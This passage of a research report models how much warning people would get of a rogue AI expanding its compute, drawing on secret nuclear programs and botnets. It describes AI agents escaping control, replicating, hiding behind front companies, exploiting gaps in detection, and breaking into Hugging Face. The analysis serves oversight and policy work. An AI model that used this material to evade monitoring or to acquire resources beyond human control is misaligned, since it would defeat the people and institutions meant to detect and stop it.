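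Suspicion didn't guarantee success. American analysts suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but looked for the wrong kind of machine. Suspicion probably does affect which projects appear in the record, though, and those run by people nobody is watching are the most likely to be missing. Every nuclear plant in the first table except Dimona belonged to a government that the United States already distrusted. The cases of Argentina and South Africa suggest that other governments build secret plants too.

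**Foreign suppliers.** Dealings with suppliers produced early clues about Dimona's heavy water, North Korea's help for Syria and North Korea's own centrifuges. Intelligence on the Khan network exposed Libya's program in 2004. But Bollfrass found that agencies typically judged import-heavy programs less accurately than others. British and American agencies watched Khan's purchases and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. West Germany sold Argentina a power reactor but overlooked Argentina's enrichment plant.

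The two findings are compatible. A suspicious order shows that somebody wants the equipment, and often who, but not where it ends up or whether it works. Montgomery argues that foreign help is often so poor that it holds a program back. If so, a long list of purchases would look more alarming than it should.

### Found but not stopped

Outsiders eventually learned of all seven nuclear plants in the first table. They stopped two, Al Kibar and Iraq's, by bombing them before either reached its goal. If outsiders generally stopped two in seven of the plants they discovered, a plant with a 50% chance of discovery would have about a one in seven chance of being discovered and then stopped.

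The delays after discovery could be much longer than the delays before it. About 22 years passed between the confirmation of Natanz and the airstrikes of 2025, and 16 years passed for Fordow. Iran enriched uranium at both sites for most of that time. Early detection still helped, because negotiations, sanctions and inspections slowed Iran down. But finer satellite images or quicker analysts would have added little to the years of warning that already existed.

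Bollfrass notes that policymakers are inclined to blame intelligence for problems they can't solve, and that American agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to hit the US mainland around the time it gained that ability.

*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* points out that sanctions and strikes work best against a program in its early stages. The evidence is usually weakest then. When Dimona was most vulnerable, the United States had only a stray remark and perhaps some photographs of a hole. However, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which relied on mistaken intelligence about weapons programs, is an argument for waiting for certainty.

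Narang thinks a hidden program is most likely to cause a crisis when great powers find it and try to end it (MIT). A government that expects such a crisis may keep its discovery quiet for a while, as the United States did over Al Kibar, and this adds to the response time.

The response was much faster when the people who found a project could shut it down themselves. Malaysian police can seize a mine's machines on the day they enter the building. OpenAI, which owned the computers, began stopping its tests within hours of the July 19 alert. The response to Raptor Train, whose devices belonged to thousands of owners, took 14 months.

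## How much warning a rogue AI expansion would give

Most projects in the historical record had a planned size. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, regardless of when outsiders found it. A rogue AI might keep growing as long as it stayed hidden, so its size at discovery would depend on how fast it grew and how well people searched.

### Three stages of an expansion

A rogue AI would probably start out running on computers it had hijacked or rented. It might then set up its own data centers through front companies that conceal who controls them. Later it might acquire factories and power plants, which would let it make chips and machines without relying on people. The stages could overlap, and an AI might never get beyond hijacked computers.

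| Stage | Nearest cases | Record of those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked or rented computers | Botnets, the AI agents of 2026 | Researchers found noisy botnets in days or months and quiet ones after years |
| Data centers run through front companies | Smuggled chips, cryptocurrency mines | Outsiders often knew that machines existed but not where they were |
| Factories and power plants | Secret nuclear plants, Biopreparat | Median lag of 2 to 14 years for nuclear plants; outsiders often saw the buildings and misread them |

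The estimates below are mostly about the point at which nobody can stop the AI from building up industrial power. Removing every copy of the AI could become impossible long before then, while it is still using other people's machines.

### Forecasts of rogue replication

In 2024 METR published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire chips and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, says an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person weeks before it could replicate by itself. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By November 2026, METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

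METR has since focused on what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists industry-wide risk assessment, AI capabilities research and AI monitoring as areas of work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

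The change of focus affects how much warning there would be. A company has logs of its own machines and can switch them off, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But an AI that got loose inside the company would start with access to some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running in the outside world by November 2026, one million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The population doubles about every six weeks at first and about every three months later. November 2026 has passed without any such population becoming publicly known, so the scenario was at least too early.

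In this scenario, removing the rogue AIs is harder than detecting them. Governments learn of them quickly but can't remove them all without shutting down most data centers, so they pursue the most harmful ones first.

### What it would cost to buy chips

A rogue AI that bought its chips could grow only as fast as its money allowed. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, by the researcher Damon Binder, a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, or $425,000 including its share of a data center. If the AI reinvested everything it earned, its stock of servers would double in

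doubling time = ln 2 × cost of a server / yearly income from a server

At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rental price assumed earlier, a server would earn about $175,000 a year and the stock of servers would double every 20 months. For the stock to double every month, each chip would have to earn about $50 an hour. These figures leave out electricity and repairs, so real growth would be slower.

Binder expects much higher earnings once AI can do everything a human worker can. He estimates that one server could then replace over a hundred people and pay for itself in about a week. This might be true for the first such AI, but competition would soon lower the price of its work. If any company could rent the same abilities for $2.50 an hour, few customers would keep paying $50.

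Theft, outside investors and rented chips could all make growth faster than calculated here. The number of hijacked machines in the Raptor Train botnet grew about sixfold in the early summer of 2023, which is consistent with doubling every month or faster. An AI could therefore plausibly double its hijacked computers in a month, at least briefly, but it is much less likely to grow that fast with data centers it had to pay for.

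### How fast factories could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on equipment, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself by reinvesting its output. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, even without new inventions. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years.

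*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes production methods can adapt to cheap robot labor and gives a central estimate of four to eight months.

Growth would start much more slowly because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains, the present economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. In a discussion of Part 1, one reader argued that chip factories might be a worse bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy would need, but he had not studied the question in detail.

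Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) looks more closely at the start of such a boom, assuming that people are still running it. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and existing suppliers of precision gears could support only about 500,000 a year, even if they sold to nobody else. As a rough check, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew almost 4.5-fold a year, doubling in under six months.

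These estimates describe an economy that builds openly. A small rogue operation could grow faster for a while by buying machines from everyone else, but its suppliers could notice it. Binder also expects a robot boom to raise the price of machinery and construction work at first. Buyers everywhere would notice the higher prices, but if many companies were building robot factories at once, one more customer would not stand out.

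### Growth and the chance of detection

Suppose an expansion starts with *S*₀ chips and the number, *S*, doubles every *D* years. Suppose also that the detection rate is proportional to its size:

*h* = *kS*

This is a natural assumption if the chips are spread over many similar sites, because the sites' detection rates add up. The constant *k* measures how well outsiders are searching.

To find the typical size at discovery, add up the detection rate over time. By the time the expansion has *S* chips, the total is *kD*(*S* − *S*₀)/ln 2. Outsiders have an even chance of having found it when this total reaches ln 2, which gives

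median growth before detection = *S* − *S*₀ = (ln 2)² / (*kD*)

Halving the doubling time therefore doubles the number of chips the AI adds before anyone finds it. If the detection rate is one a year at 10,000 chips, *k* is 0.0001. An expansion that doubles every year adds about 4,800 chips by the median discovery time, and one that doubles every month adds about 58,000.

The number of chips at the start doesn't affect this result, though it does affect how long discovery takes. The total computing done before discovery also doesn't depend on how fast the expansion grows. With *k* at 0.0001, the median expansion uses about 6,900 chip-years, the equivalent of 6,900 chips running for a year. Slow growth spreads this over several years, and fast growth concentrates most of it in the last few months. At the chip speeds assumed earlier for hidden data centers, 6,900 chip-years is about 7 × 10²⁵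 operations. That is above the two stricter limits proposed for training an AI model, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and well below the loosest, 10²⁷.

A fast expansion has therefore done no more total computing than a slow one by the time outsiders find it, but it has more chips and is closer to its next doubling.

### From detection to response

The table turns these results into warning times. It assumes the AI starts with 100 chips and aims for one million, about the size of the largest cluster Koopmanschap and Barten think could be hidden today. It also assumes that outsiders understand what they have found as soon as they find it. The last column subtracts 14 months for the response, which is how long it took to shut down Raptor Train.

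| Doubling time | Median chips added before discovery | One chance in ten of adding more than | Median time to discovery | Warning time | Time left after a 14-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,800 | 16,000 | 5.6 years | 7.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 6 months | 9,600 | 32,000 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 months | 19,200 | 64,000 | 1.9 years | 17 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 58,000 | 192,000 | 9 months | 4 months | None; 10 months too late |

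Outsiders find faster expansions sooner but get less warning of them, so detection lag alone is a misleading measure of how well they did. They find the fastest expansion after nine months and the slowest after more than five years. Halving the doubling time cuts the warning by more than half, because the AI is one doubling closer to its goal at discovery and each remaining doubling takes half as long.

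In the bottom row, the AI doubles its chips every month, growing from 100 to a million in just over 13 months. A 14-month response would come too late even if outsiders discovered the AI on the first day, so better detection would not be enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar loss of response time in international agreements. It models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because it could use far more chips at once. In this example, monitoring can deter cheating at an acceptable cost only while the catch-up time exceeds 6.89 months, so the agreement becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. The numbers are illustrative, but whatever their exact values, faster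 growth in computing leaves less time to act after a discovery.

Growth might also speed up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers models in which AI improves AI, and notes that the basic equations don't show how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Officials who measured the doubling time soon after discovery could therefore overestimate how long they had.

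### Changing the assumptions

The detection rate of one a year at 10,000 chips is an illustration, and the real rate could be very different. Malaysian police find each illegal cryptocurrency mine at a rate of perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 a year, and a typical mine uses as much power as 75 chips. If a rogue AI kept 10,000 chips in sites like these, and police found them equally often, it would face raids at a rate of 40 to 90 a year. An expansion that doubled every year would add only 50 to 120 chips before it lost a site.

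But a raid might not confirm that a rogue AI was involved. The police would have found a room of unexplained servers, and they might sell the equipment and close the case. At Dimona and Al Kibar, years passed before anyone understood the first clue. A rogue AI that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold during a year of such confusion.

Evidence from chip smuggling suggests a lower detection rate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Outsiders still know little about where most of them are. If the detection rate were a tenth of the one in the table, every figure for chips added would be ten times as high, and the median for monthly doubling would be about 580,000 chips.

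The detection rate may also rise more slowly or more quickly than the number of chips. The next table keeps the rate at one detection a year for 10,000 chips and varies how steeply it rises with the number of chips.

| How the detection rate changes with size | Median size at discovery, doubling every year | Median size at discovery, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of size | 1,200 chips | 89,000 chips |
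| In proportion to size | 4,900 chips | 58,000 chips |
| With the square of size | 9,800 chips | 34,000 chips |

A square-root relationship might apply if new sites resembled the ones outsiders had already missed. A steeper relationship might apply if the AI put its chips in a few large buildings, since satellite searches work much better above about 10 megawatts. Fast growth leads to a larger size at discovery in every row, but the size of the increase varies widely.

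In the extreme case, the detection rate doesn't rise with size at all. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, the median time to discovery would be 2.3 years. An AI that doubled every month would by then have doubled almost 28 times and would have 22 billion chips, about a thousand times the world's stock at the end of 2025. It would run out of chips to acquire long before that. The supply of chips, money and electricity limits any expansion, so the formula is useful only while the AI is small compared with the market it buys from.

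*k* could also fall over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that copies better at escaping detection would tend to replace worse ones. Outsiders would remove the conspicuous copies first, so the expansion would become harder to find as it grew.

### Whether the historical cases are a good guide

People provided much of the decisive evidence in the nuclear cases, and a rogue AI might have no human insiders. But it would need people for physical work until robots could replace them. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 40,000 workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Even a modest data center needs electricians and someone to repair the cooling.

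These workers would know about the building without knowing who controlled the company, much as most people at Oak Ridge worked there without knowing what the project was for. An electrician could report an odd customer, but would have no particular reason to. Human sources would therefore provide weaker evidence than they did about Iraq or the Soviet Union, and that evidence would weaken further as robots improved.

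A rogue AI may also be better at hiding than any government. It could be more patient and consistent than human staff, and it might know what investigators look for. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* observes that developers train AI systems on texts describing how people detect malicious behavior.

On the other hand, a rogue AI would have no territory from which to exclude inspectors. Iraqi guards kept inspectors waiting at a gate for three days while the equipment disappeared, and North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. A company fronting for a rogue AI couldn't do that, because police with a warrant can enter its premises and a court can order its bank to hand over records. This is a large advantage over the nuclear cases, although a government that profited from the company or wanted to use the AI might protect the company.

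Rapid progress in AI could help either side. Allison and Herzog model this contest for secret nuclear programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They give concealment a score that starts at 20 and detection a score that starts at 50. The concealment score rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, while the detection score goes up in occasional steps. If *G* is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance that outsiders detect a program is

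P(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4*G*))

Detection is almost certain at the start, when *G* is −30. If concealment gets far ahead of detection, the chance of detection falls to a minimum of 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt a secret program at a rate of 0.05 a year. They also consider a crash effort to improve detection, with larger and earlier steps and a steeper curve. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

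| Doubling time of tools that aid concealment | Ordinary progress in detection | Crash effort on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If states also attempted more secret programs when they expected to get away with them, the figures in the bottom row would rise to 76 and 59 percent.

The bottom row depends heavily on the model's assumptions. With these settings, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months, or 17 months with the crash effort, and the chance of detection then drops to the assumed floor. The 33 percent result comes mostly from that floor and the assumed rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, and they explicitly exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals.

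Still, the model illustrates why a single improvement in detection might gain only a few months against something that improves continuously. But detection can also improve in frequent steps. Hugging Face noticed its intruders with software that used a language model, and a company can update such software far more often than governments launch satellites.

### Expansion in plain sight, and harm without expansion

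The historical comparison is weakest for an AI that builds openly. It could work through legally registered companies that pay taxes and sell useful products. The locations of its factories would be public, but outsiders would still have to discover who was making the decisions. That problem is closer to detecting the weapons work behind Biopreparat's vaccine laboratories than to finding a secret underground site.

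Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an AI that escapes and gathers resources by itself from one that an institution deliberately installs and that gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider the installed AI the more urgent problem, because current systems already have the abilities it requires. People also tend to check a useful system less carefully over time and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings could reveal this drift, and Bollinger and colleagues rate them as highly feasible to monitor but only moderately valuable as evidence.

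The detection rates in this section might not apply to an AI in this position, since no one would regard it as hidden. Ordinary business supervision would offer some protection, because auditors, lenders and regulators ask who controls a large company, and it is hard to build a power plant without answering them. But they usually accept a human name on a form, which apparently worked for Supermicro's alleged accomplices.

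A rogue AI might also do great harm without expanding. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, terrorists use a small cluster of AI instances to develop a pathogen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without acquiring any chips of their own. Measuring the growth of an AI's resources would give no warning of harms that need little computing. The estimates here apply only to a system that must expand to achieve its aims.

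### What would lengthen the warning

An expansion that doubles every three months is a useful test case because, in the earlier table, it leaves only three months to spare. There are several ways to increase that margin.

| Change | Warning time | Time left after the response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 3 months |
| Detection rate ten times as high | 27 months | 13 months |
| Doubling time of six months instead of three | 40 months | 26 months |
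| Response in 2 months instead of 14 | 17 months | 15 months |

Slowing the growth helps most in this example. Doubling the doubling time achieves more than searching ten times as well.

A chip registry would mainly raise the detection rate. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. They would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. A registry would be most useful against front companies, because they need to acquire chips. It would do little about hijacked household computers. It would also miss a rogue AI on a registered server unless someone checked what the server was running, so monitoring how chips are used matters as much as knowing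 where they are.

Customer checks by cloud providers could slow a rogue AI's expansion as well as expose it, because verifying who is renting chips makes each new account take longer to open, even when the check catches no one. *Rogue Replication Timeline* suggests this may not achieve much. In its scenario, governments eventually require thorough checks, but many rogue AIs still get past them, partly with help from people they pay or deceive.

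The scenario also shows why a company might not report a rogue AI. A cloud provider notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency and realizes that a highly capable AI may be behind them. Reporting this would probably mean having the AI confiscated without compensation, so someone at the company copies the model and sells access to it. The episode is fictional, but real providers would also have a reason not to report a large customer, because they would lose the income. A legal duty to report would help, as would a guarantee that companies do not lose money by complying.

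Incident reporting would shorten the time between the first clue and confirmation. In the OpenAI case, staff had seen agents using an unsanctioned message board more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the two companies did not connect their findings until after the break-in had ended. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory as an existing example. Run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, it collects publicly shared conversations with AI systems and has documented hundreds of incidents. They warn that monitors using only public sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold the most informative records.

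Early warning does not shorten the response itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources in advance, and setting aside an isolated machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. Much of the response to Iran's enrichment plants was bargaining and pressure, which might have no effect on a rogue AI. Responders would have to cut off the AI's computers, money or power directly.

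They would also have to agree on what they were facing. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. The players learned after about a week of game time that it was uncontrolled AI, but RAND had written that into the scenario. Even OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

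If an AI doubled its chips every month, a response would have to succeed within about four months of the median discovery to keep it below a million chips. Of the botnets and nuclear plants in the record, only Conficker and perhaps Al Kibar drew a deliberate response that quickly.
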